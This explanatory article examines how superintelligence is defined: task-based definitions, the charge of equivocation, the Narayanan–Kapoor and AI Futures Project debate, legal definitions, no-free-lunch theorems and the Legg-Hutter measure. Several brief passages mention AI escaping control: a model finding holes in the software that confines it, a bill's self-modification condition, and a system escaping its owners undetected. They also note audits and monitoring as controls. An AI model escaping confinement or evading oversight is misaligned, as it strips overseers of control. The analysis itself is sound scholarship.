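# Task-based definitions of superintelligence and the charge of equivocation

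## Why the meaning of "superintelligence" is disputed

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds the human one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and people now use it in company plans, in forecasts of the next decade and in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. Most of them would accept this rough definition, but they disagree about what "exceeds" covers. On a modest reading, a superintelligent system outperforms people on some stated range of tasks. On a much more demanding reading, it also keeps improving with no obvious ceiling and can gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

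Official usage has recently added a third reading, weaker than the other two. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The stated reason, according to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's systems do much more than imitate or automate pieces of human intelligence. But Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the new term keeps the old one's definition in US law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. An ordinary spam filter would seem to qualify. The week before, as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super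 intelligence', wins". The term must mean something else in that speech, because a spam filter gives its owner little advantage.

Journalists have had to explain to readers which sense of "superintelligence" is meant. When Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he meant a self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually all domains, not Trump's new label. Even this definition combines two properties, superior performance and self-improvement, and a system could have either without the other.

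### Equivocation

Equivocation is a fallacy in which a word changes meaning between the steps of an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. Suppose someone argues that a neighbour is strong because he carried a piano up three flights of stairs, that a strong leader can hold a quarrelling party together, and that the neighbour could therefore hold the party together if he led it. Both premises may well be true, but "strong" refers to muscle in the first and authority in the second. No single meaning of the word makes both premises true and the argument valid.

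The speaker has two honest ways to repair this. He can keep one meaning throughout, but then one of his premises will be false or unsupported. Or he can add a linking premise, a claim that bridges the two meanings, such as that people who carry pianos also command loyalty, and look for evidence for it.

Critics suspect that defenders of the term "superintelligence" define it as a system that beats humans at many tasks, but argue that it could be catastrophic by assuming a system that grows without limit and can overpower everyone else. Unless a further premise links the two descriptions, evidence that machines are beating humans at tasks is not yet evidence for the catastrophe.

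A task-based definition of "superintelligence" requires a system to outperform a stated group of people on stated tasks by a stated margin. The strong sense of the word adds open-ended growth and the capacity for decisive advantage. Critics who accuse someone of sliding between the two senses grant that each makes sense by itself. Some critics make the blunter charge that the word has no coherent meaning, and defenders offer definitions in response to this charge.

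### The complaint of incoherence

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent version of the complaint in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, whose large effects take decades to spread. They accept that AI will become far more advanced, but they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

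Narayanan and Kapoor object to a familiar chart that places species along a line of rising intelligence and shows a self-improving AI climbing past the human mark. Intelligence, they argue, has no good definition for comparisons between species, let alone one that would put them all on a single scale. For example, a bat navigates by echoes, and a bird called Clark's nutcracker can find thousands of seeds that it buried months before. Anyone who wants to rank the two, and then place a lawyer above or below them, has to decide how much each skill counts, and no natural standard settles that. ITWeb's opinion piece *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* similarly argues that speed, recall, reasoning and judgement are different capacities in machines, and that the word "superintelligence" risks reducing them to one property that can simply be increased.

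Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence would be the wrong thing to measure even if somebody produced the missing scale. In their view, the effects of AI on the world depend on power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not, because they have more knowledge and better tools and technology. In a sense, they remark, modern humans are already "superintelligent" next to pre-technological ones, although a chart that ranks species by their brains would put both at the same point.

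### Intelligence, capability and power

An AI model that is good at finding flaws in software illustrates the difference between intelligence, capability and power. Its intelligence, if the word has a use here, is whatever general aptitude lets it learn this skill and many others. Its capability is what it can do when asked, such as finding a flaw in the code of a bank's payment system. Its power over the bank is the ability to move the bank's money, which requires a network connection, login details, computing time and no one stopping it. If the same model runs on an isolated computer, its capability is unchanged, but its power over the bank falls to almost nothing. A junior clerk with the right password can move the money even though he could not find the flaw.

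Narayanan and Kapoor use this distinction to restate the fear of superintelligence without using the word. Rising capability may give AI systems more and more power, which may end in a loss of human control. They accept that capability is likely to keep rising indefinitely, but they disagree with people who fear superintelligence about where to intervene. Those people, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe them, doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining catastrophic amounts of power, so they rely on alignment, the attempt to keep powerful systems from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power, using audits, monitoring, and the security rule that a program gets only the access its job requires.

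For the charge of equivocation this matters a good deal. Someone who shows that a system beats people at a list of tasks has shown capability, and still owes an account of how the system comes by power. (The two are not wholly independent. A model that finds holes in a bank's software may also find them in the software that confines it.)

### "Incoherent or impossible"

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They state this in a parenthesis, as a premise, and don't specify which definitions make it incoherent and which make it impossible. That division is fairly easy to reconstruct from the April essay, and it produces a dilemma.

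"Superintelligence" can mean a system with far more intelligence than a human, a point far along the line on the chart. This definition has all the problems of the line and is incoherent. The word can also mean a system that far outperforms humans at the things that matter in the world. This definition is clear enough to test, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that hardly anything will meet it. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Machines easily beat humans at chess because it rewards fast sequential calculation, which few tasks outside games do. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* list three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and limits of knowledge (medical research). He argues that most tasks are not like chess. He and Kapoor believe that in many of them trained people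 already perform close to the best that the subject allows, and they have made specific predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

The "impossible" half depends heavily on the choice of opponent. If the humans may use the same AI they are competing against, they can always copy its answer, so no system will ever beat them by much. By that standard, even a chess engine doesn't surpass a person who owns a copy of it. Narayanan and Kapoor choose a fairer opponent for their forecasting prediction, trained humans with simple automated tools, which makes it a much better claim because it could turn out false.

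A good definition must avoid both failures. It must specify its tasks, its human opponents and its margin, so that people who disagree about everything else could still agree on whether a system meets it. It must also set a standard that some system could meet. A definition can satisfy both requirements and still be so weak that existing software qualifies. The executive order's definition is coherent, and many systems already satisfy it, but nothing alarming follows from that. The less a definition demands, the more the argument for catastrophe has to rely on further premises linking systems that meet the definition to catastrophe.

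### The AI Futures Project's answer and the charge of talking past

The best-known reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, appeared between the April essay and the September guide. The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. In the reply, the group responds separately to the charges of incoherence and impossibility.

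The AI Futures Project answers the objection that superintelligence is incoherent by drawing on a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* turns the usual objections to superintelligence against the idea of a machine larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. It is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and if weight is the measure, a hot air balloon might have negative size. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a human. The Project thinks of intelligence in the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that would make bad predictions about what Mozart or the shrew would do.

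The joke about the jumbo jet rightly shows that a comparison can be unclear in the middle but clear at the ends. The jet is longer, taller, heavier and bulkier than a person, so nobody has to decide how much length counts against weight. Likewise, we wouldn't need a single scale to compare people with a system that beat them at every task on a sensible list. This refutes the claim that no comparison could make sense, but it doesn't support the strong sense of "superintelligence", because a jet's size doesn't imply that it will keep growing or take control of anything. The joke about a human on top of a train, who together with the train is larger than either alone, is weaker. It mocks the idea that people plus AI will stay ahead of AI, but whether people keep control of the train is part of what the two sides dispute.

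The AI Futures Project grants that some tasks have a minimum error rate that nobody can beat, but it sees no reason why that minimum should lie at the human level, and it doubts that there is a single human level. The best performer in a village of a hundred loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world, and better tools raise the mark again. On this view, treating the current champion as the limit is like clocking the fastest human runner at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. The group also argues that evolution on the savanna did not select humans for accurate forecasting. These points reflect what it calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. It expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI research and the better AI improves it further, to carry systems past any limit calculated from human performance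 within two to ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the September guide that this "mostly talks past us", and declined to answer it point by point. They attribute the text to Scott Alexander, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, and complain in particular that:

- he treats recursive self-improvement as the crux, while they think it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems and a better technical design does not remove them;
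- he argues from the biological limits of humans, while they had rejected a biological idea of human ability from the start and count tools, AI included, as part of it;
- he and they disagree about how fast AI is spreading even now.

The complaint about biology is partly right. The savanna argument does concern the unaided brain, and Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that an unaided brain was near any limit. But the same passage of the reply also describes human records falling as tools improve, which is an argument about people with tools. Both sides agree that human performance is not fixed. Alexander takes this to show that today's best performance is not a limit, while Narayanan and Kapoor take it to show that human performance will rise along with that of machines. Both can be right, in which case the comparison depends on whether human or machine performance rises faster, and neither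 side settles this.

The gap is wider on self-improvement, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan still defended the framework as correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity, and explained why recursive self-improvement did not worry him.

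### Two ways to rescue the concept

On 12 November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a joint statement in Asterisk with three *AI 2027* co-authors, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two camps agreed on a definition of "strong AGI", a concept close to superintelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks.) They define strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, generalise, act on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything humans can do just as well, but faster and cheaper. The signatories concede that other writers use AGI, ASI (artificial superintelligence) and superintelligence loosely for the same thing.

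Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone built and deployed such systems within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. This is hard to reconcile with the view that every concept in this area is incoherent. But they hold that any kind of AGI is "a joint property of the system and its environment", which developers cannot produce in a laboratory by making models larger, because it requires slow interaction with the real world. Their objection is now about whether, where and how fast such systems could be developed, rather than whether the terms mean anything.

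Defenders of the term "superintelligence" can define it by tasks, specifying what a system must do better than whom, or by forms. Bostrom distinguishes three forms: speed superintelligence (a mind like a human one but much faster), collective superintelligence (a large number of minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing group) and quality superintelligence (a mind about as fast as a human one but vastly better at thinking). "Humans in the cloud" combines both approaches. Matching top humans is a task-based criterion, while "faster" and "coordinate with each other" describe features of speed and collective superintelligence.

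## What a task-based definition says

"Better than humans" means little without four details: the tasks to compare, the people the system has to beat (the human baseline), the required margin, and the time and money each side may spend. "Humans in the cloud" specifies most of them. The tasks are virtually everything humans can do, the baseline is top humans, and the system must at least match them in quality while being faster and cheaper.

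Changing the task, the baseline or the resource limits in a task-based definition can change whether the same system counts as superhuman. Suppose a program translates contracts more accurately than the average professional but less accurately than the ten best, and needs a night on a large computing cluster for each contract. It is superhuman if the baseline is the average professional and there is no limit on time or computing power, but not if the baseline is the ten best or the client needs the translation within a few hours. If the task is translation in general, the program's performance on contracts isn't enough to decide. People could disagree about whether the program is superhuman while agreeing on every fact about it, because they are using different definitions.

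In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds the same gaps in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks". The phrase leaves open at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Until someone makes those choices, no result could count against the claim, so no result can establish it either.

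### How published definitions fill the blanks

Bostrom's 2014 definition, which *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes in full, covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest. Bostrom called it tentative. It doesn't specify which humans to compare against or quantify "greatly", and it doesn't mention time or cost. His 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* set a stricter baseline, requiring the system to be far ahead of even the most capable human minds in nearly all fields, among which he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science.

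In 2014, Bostrom also deliberately left open how the intellect works and whether it has conscious experience. Much of the appeal of defining superintelligence by performance is that people who disagree about machine consciousness can still agree about a score. Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligence, which vastly outperforms people in one area and is useless outside it. Erler and Müller's examples are Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi. Superintelligence in this narrow sense has existed for nearly thirty years, so the set of tasks has to be broad if the word is to refer to something that doesn't exist yet.

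*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for ranking AI systems. As Aguilera Briones describes it, the scale separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle, and its levels run from "emerging" to "superhuman", defined by human percentiles. A system at the top level outperforms everyone. The scale grades autonomy separately, so a system could reach the top without acting on its own initiative. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. It describes superintelligent systems as ones that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

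AGI definitions vary so much that some are more demanding than the weaker definitions of superintelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The essay *Keep the Future Human* calls a system "full" AGI only if it performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems beyond that level. As the essay points out, no human meets that standard for AGI, though a large group of top experts might if they could be combined. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "illusion of consensus" for this problem, in which people use the same term and assume that they share a goal. They include "superintelligence" among the affected terms.

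### A margin with a number

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts how AI might come to automate AI research, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) by an unusually exact margin. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between an ASI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. According to a note to the model, the system would have to fully automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States at that level of quality, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

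The Project has to say what "twice the gap" means for something like legal drafting, which has no natural unit. It imagines drawing people without end from the process that produced the relevant population, as if from parallel Earths. It then asks what share of them the AI would outperform, and converts that share into a number of standard deviations above the median on a normal curve. If *s* stands for that number, the condition is

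*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × (*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)).

With the median at zero, the ASI must be three times as far from the median as the best human. Suppose that the best human in some job is one in a thousand, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The ASI must then reach about 9.3 standard deviations, a level that roughly one person in a hundred billion billion would attain. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. Although the definition is exact, it is very hard to measure, because an evaluator would have to extend the human curve far beyond any actual person, and two competent evaluators might well extend it differently.

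The "median professional" is imaginary too. The Project means the median if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained professionally for the job. Otherwise the standard would depend on how many people enter each profession and how able they are.

Such a margin can't exist on a task with a ceiling. If good bookkeepers already add up a column without mistakes, no machine can do it much better. The words "virtually all" allow for a few such tasks. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that trained people already perform near the limit in many of the fields that matter, hardly any system could satisfy the definition, however good its design. Whether superintelligence in this sense is possible therefore depends partly on the tasks.

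The Project's list of milestones also shows how much the margin matters. The milestone just before ASI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. ASI covers the same tasks with practically the same baseline and adds only the margin. Neither milestone includes continued growth, which the Project models separately.

### Definitions in law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. None of the passages in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* defines "super intelligence". Trump explained that "super" was the best and simplest word. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page accord's commitments on controls and audits apply to companies that develop and deploy "frontier models". A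 company can keep these commitments without deciding whether any of its models is superintelligent.

The executive order of the same day may lead to a federal definition. It gives the President's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for a law, which only Congress could enact. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, the adviser must also consider whether the new definition should modify, expand upon or supersede the legal definition of AI.

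Congress already has a definition in front of it, and a much stronger one. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. The bill sets three conditions for artificial superintelligence, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- it can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives;
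- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it may be able to alter or improve itself without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and so put humanity at grave risk.

The bill's condition about tasks is surprisingly weak. A system only has to match humans on most tasks, and those humans could be anyone. The condition about self-modification and escape is what makes the bill's superintelligence frightening. It brings the definition part of the way to the strong sense of the word, but a system could escape human control once without growing indefinitely or gaining a decisive advantage over anyone.

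A definition can avoid equivocation by including the danger. Any system that meets the bill's definition threatens human control, so the threat needs no separate argument. But performance on tasks is then not enough to show that a system is superintelligent. A machine that beat every human at every task on a long list but could not alter itself would fall outside the definition. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't prove that superintelligence in the bill's sense is near, because they don't show that a system meets the condition that makes it dangerous.

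The bill also sets developers' duties without relying on the word "superintelligence". A developer that trained a system with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part in federal testing, and would pay at least a million dollars a day if it refused. The word appears in the instructions for the testing programme, which would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and would propose responses, possibly including nationalization. A February 2026 copy of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the bill as proposed and not enacted.

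The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Definition | Tasks | Humans to beat | Margin | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | practically every field | the best human brains | "much smarter" | open |
| Bostrom, 2014 | virtually all domains of interest | "humans" | "greatly exceeds" | open |
| Morris and colleagues, top general level | a wide range of non-physical tasks | everyone | any lead | open |
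| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | essentially all cognitive tasks | all humans | "significantly" | open |
| AI Futures Project, ASI | virtually all cognitive tasks; in practice, 95% of US remote jobs | the best human | twice the gap from median professional to best human | a large technology company's resources, three months to prepare |
| U.S. Congress, Senate bill | most domains or tasks | "human" performance | none; a draw is enough | open |

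Few task-based definitions specify how long a system may take or how much it may cost to run. This omission matters for any argument about the effects of superintelligent systems, because a machine that outperforms the best chemist at a thousand times the price will change chemistry much less than one that costs pennies.

### Superiority on every task

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that intelligence has many dimensions and that no natural standard fixes how much each one counts. To see when this is a problem, suppose a human scores 50 on each of five tasks, and two AI systems attempt the same tasks.

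| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Plain average | Average if tasks 4 and 5 count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 20 | 15 | 58 | 46 |
| System B | 90 | 85 | 80 | 60 | 55 | 74 | 69 |

System A beats the human on a plain average but loses if the last two tasks count double. The ranking reverses when those two tasks have about 1.6 times the weight of the others. The complaint fully applies to systems like A, because whether A is "more intelligent" than the human depends on the weights, and nothing about A or the human determines what the weights should be.

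This argument fails for System B, which is ahead of the human on every task. If we multiply each of B's leads by the task's weight and add the results, the sum is positive whatever positive weights we choose. We also don't need to assume that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another, as we would when taking an average. We only need to know who did better on each task. So a definition that requires superiority on every task needs no single scale of intelligence, and someone who rejects such scales can still accept it. Where neither side is ahead on every task, as with the bat and the nutcracker, the method gives no ranking, which seems right.

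But superintelligence has to *far* exceed the human intellect, and the size of B's lead does depend on the weights. B leads by about 40 points if nearly all the weight is on the first task, but by only about 5 if it is on the last. To avoid depending on the weights, a definition must require the margin on each task separately, in a unit that makes sense for every task. The AI Futures Project tries to provide such a unit by using standard deviations, and the need for one justifies its odd parallel Earths better than precision for its own sake does.

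The phrase "virtually all", which many of these definitions use, weakens the result a little further. Suppose B scored 45 on the last task instead of 55. With equal weights on the other four, B would still score higher overall unless the last task carried more than about 85 percent of the total weight. One such exception hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a great deal if an argument depends on that task. A system could beat people at virtually everything but be poor at working undetected, and we could then infer little from its other successes about whether it could escape its owners.

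### The supersized machine

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, mocks people who would apply the complaint to every system, including B. It solemnly notes that prominent computer scientists, and academics in philosophy and physics, have begun to believe that machines may one day become as large as humans, and it promises at least seven arguments against the idea.

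The jumbo jet corresponds to System B in the example. The difficult cases in the AI Futures Project's retelling resemble System A, and they give no reason to doubt that the jet is large. One is a black hole a millimetre across with the mass of a planet, which is enormous by mass and tiny by volume. Another is a hollow object, which may be large or small depending on whether the empty space counts.

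Size, however, is unusually easy to compare. It has only a few dimensions, everybody agrees on what they are, and most can be measured with a tape measure or scales, so a person can check them all and confirm that the jet is superior in each. Nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. Human cognitive tasks have no obvious end, and people keep inventing new ones, so a system that leads on every task tested so far may still trail on the next. The parody shows that superiority in every dimension is a coherent idea, but leaves open whether anyone could recognize it in a machine. The Project wasn't sure how much depended on this point, since Narayanan and Kapoor eventually agree that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing.

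### Fuzzy concepts and untested tasks

Scott Alexander suggests a way to do without a complete list of tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he argues that ordinary concepts are bundles of useful correlations. The claim that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother summarizes many smaller claims about lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and grip. One word can summarize them all because they are usually true or false together. "Strength" is still a useful word even though there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger.

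Alexander thinks intelligence is about as coherent a concept as strength. He reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and math SAT scores, and of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. He says people could fairly abandon the concept of strength if arm strength turned out to be unrelated to grip strength, and neither was related to winning fights.

Unlike superiority on a list of tasks, correlations between abilities let us infer performance on untested tasks from performance on tested ones. Somebody who is excellent at algebra, essays and chess will probably learn accountancy quickly. A forecaster who wants to know what a new AI system will do outside the laboratory needs this kind of inference, because no one can test everything in advance.

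However, the best evidence for the correlations comes from people. Alexander traces them partly to causes that people share, such as schooling, health and the structure of the brain. He explains the correlations in machines differently, by the tendency of larger networks with more training data to do better at a wide variety of tasks. GPT-4, for example, beats GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT. That is good evidence, but it compares models with each other rather than with humans. Suppose that System A's predecessor scored 80, 75, 70, 10 and 5. A is better at all five tasks, and the correlation among models is perfect, yet both have the same lopsided profile next to a human. Models can therefore improve at every task and still have an important weakness. When *A Definition of AGI* applied tests of human abilities to the models of 2025, it found a "jagged" profile, with strong results where knowledge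 helps and serious deficits in storing long-term memories.

Alexander also defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, using the example of a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. Whoever opens the box becomes stronger. He claims only that the idea is coherent, and refers readers elsewhere for reasons to think such an explosion might happen. The example has one box, so it shows only one gain in strength. For growth to continue, the extra strength would have to open another box with more steroids in it, and we can't work out from the concept of strength whether there is one.

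### Who picks the tasks

System B wins on every task on the list, but that result depends on which tasks the list includes. Leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and B's win was guaranteed only for positive weights. If a critic adds a sixth task on which B scores 30, B is no longer superior on everything.

Aguilera Briones argues that the decisive weakness of performance-based definitions is that superiority on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which is usually chosen by the party making the claim. The preprint tests a version of a common claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdict depends on the choice of tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passes if the standard is "many tasks" and the chosen tasks seem broad enough. It fails by the standard of *A Definition of AGI*,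 which also uses a well-educated adult as its baseline but requires parity across ten areas of ability.

Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions alone, and acknowledges in the preprint that independent raters still have to repeat the work. The evidence about models is also old now, and a newer system might pass both tests. That would settle the argument about that system, but the same problem would arise with the next list.

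Definitions of superintelligence leave somewhat less room for choosing favourable tasks than this claim about AGI, because they refer to "virtually all cognitive tasks" rather than "many". But no one can test all the tasks, so someone has to choose a sample. The AI Futures Project draws on the American labour market, which nobody designed to make AI companies look good. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI by "economically valuable work". Such lists are hard to manipulate, but they replace cognition with whatever employers pay for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that definitions like the charter's reduce complicated social, scientific and engineering questions to economic measures alone.

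Aguilera Briones proposes to fix the range of tasks before anyone sees a system's results, and to apply any later change only to future tests. The preprint treats who wrote the list as a separate question and records it along with who profits from the verdict. This separation seems sensible, because a developer may commit in advance to a broad and difficult list, while an outside body may impose a narrow one. The objection is therefore strongest against lists that someone wrote after seeing the scores. If critics and defenders agreed on a list beforehand, they would have few grounds for accusing each other.

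Some tasks are hard to test because people disagree about the right answers. Erler and Müller discuss a proposal for an AI adviser that would be better informed than any human moral expert and better at processing the information. They think such an adviser would count as superhuman at moral reasoning without being an AGI. But to test this, an examiner would have to take sides in the moral disputes that the adviser was supposed to help with. Bostrom's 1998 definition has the same problem, since its fields include general wisdom, and an examiner would first have to decide which answers were wise.

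## Which tasks count: no-free-lunch theorems and universal measures of intelligence

Anyone who chooses the tasks for a test of intelligence can choose ones that favor a particular system. One way to avoid this is to count every possible task. Critics of general intelligence reply with the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Defenders have a measure that covers every task a computer could generate and can still rank agents, because it gives simple tasks more weight. People often overstate what the theorem and the measure prove.

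### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in their 1997 paper *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns methods that search a finite set of points for good values. Each point has a hidden value, and a method checks one new point at a time. It may use the values found so far to choose the next point. A function is one assignment of values to the points. On average over all possible functions, every such method does equally well, including one that picks points at random. This holds for any score that depends only on the values found.

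An example with three points shows why. If each point has the value 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions, written here as their values at points 1, 2 and 3: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Two methods search for a 1. One checks point 3 first, and the other checks point 1 first.

| Functions | How many | Finds a 1 at once, point 3 first | Finds a 1 at once, point 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
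| All | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Non-decreasing (000, 001, 011, 111) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Starting at point 3 is better for 001 and 011, and starting at point 1 is better for their mirror images, 100 and 110. These advantages cancel over all eight functions. If we know that the values never fall from left to right, we can rule out 100 and 110 but not 001 and 011, so starting at point 3 is better overall.

Learning from earlier results doesn't help on the full set either. Suppose a method checks point 3 and finds a 0. The functions 000, 010, 100 and 110 remain possible, and points 1 and 2 each have the value 1 in two of these four. Whatever a method has found, each unchecked point is still a 1 in exactly half of the remaining functions.

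Some restrictions on the possible functions still leave the methods tied. If we know only that exactly one of the three points is a 1, the possible functions are 100, 010 and 001, and each method succeeds on its first try in one case out of three. The restriction favours no method because it tells us nothing about where the 1 is. Knowledge of the problem favours one method over another only if it makes some arrangements of the same values more likely than others.

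*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) discusses a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for machine learning. All learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs they haven't seen, when that error is averaged uniformly over every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs. An algorithm that does better than average on some rules must therefore do worse on others.

### What the theorem rules out

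System B beat the human on every task, and therefore on any weighted average. No search method can beat another on every possible function, because its unweighted average would then be higher, and under the no-free-lunch theorem the averages are equal. So "all tasks" in a definition of superintelligence can't mean every mathematically possible problem. Majumdar adds that a wide enough class of tasks includes undecidable ones, such as determining whether any given program will ever finish. No algorithm can solve these in every case, however much data it has.

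The theorem doesn't rule out superiority to humans on real-world tasks. If it did, it would also rule out humans doing better than random search on those tasks, since it applies to human searchers too. Averaged over all possible functions, a person does no better than random search, but people still find their lost keys faster than random search would, because keys tend to be where people put things down.

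The uniform average gives almost no weight to regularities of that kind. With 20 points instead of three, there are 1,048,576 functions, and only 21 of them are non-decreasing. More generally, almost all the functions in the average are noise, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

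Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that real problems tend to yield data far simpler than a uniform draw would, and that neural networks are similarly biased toward simplicity. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. In their experiments, network designs meant for images could compress datasets from apparently unrelated fields, and language models were biased toward simple sequences even before training. One learner can therefore suit a wide range of real tasks without violating the no-free-lunch theorems.

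How wide the range is remains a separate question. Low complexity means that there is a pattern, but a learner may still be unable to find it. For example, well-encrypted text has a fairly short description, made up of the original message, the key and the encryption program, but it looks like noise to anyone without the key.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built the preference for simplicity into a definition. In *Universal Intelligence*, published in 2007, they began with an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a score:

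Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has done and observed so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that answers each action with an observation and a reward. A maze, a chess opponent and a simulated stock exchange would all count.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
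- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program on a fixed reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of program halves it.
- Σ_μ adds up the results over all computable environments.

Suppose that only three games exist and that their shortest programs take 2, 4 and 10 bits. Two agents, P and Q, play them.

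| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/1024 | |
| Agent P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Agent Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 |

P gets the higher score although Q does better in two of the three games. Q's perfect result in the third game adds less than 0.001 to its score.

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the measure, because the theorem assumes that every function counts the same and the measure weights them unequally. The unequal weights favour agents that learn over agents that happen to start in the right place. The function 001 and its mirror image 100 are about equally simple, so the weights don't favour checking point 3 first. But if an agent has seen nineteen 1s in a row and has to guess the twentieth value, 1 is the better guess, because a program for "all 1s" is shorter than a program for "nineteen 1s and then a 0". Under a uniform average,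 both guesses would be equally good.

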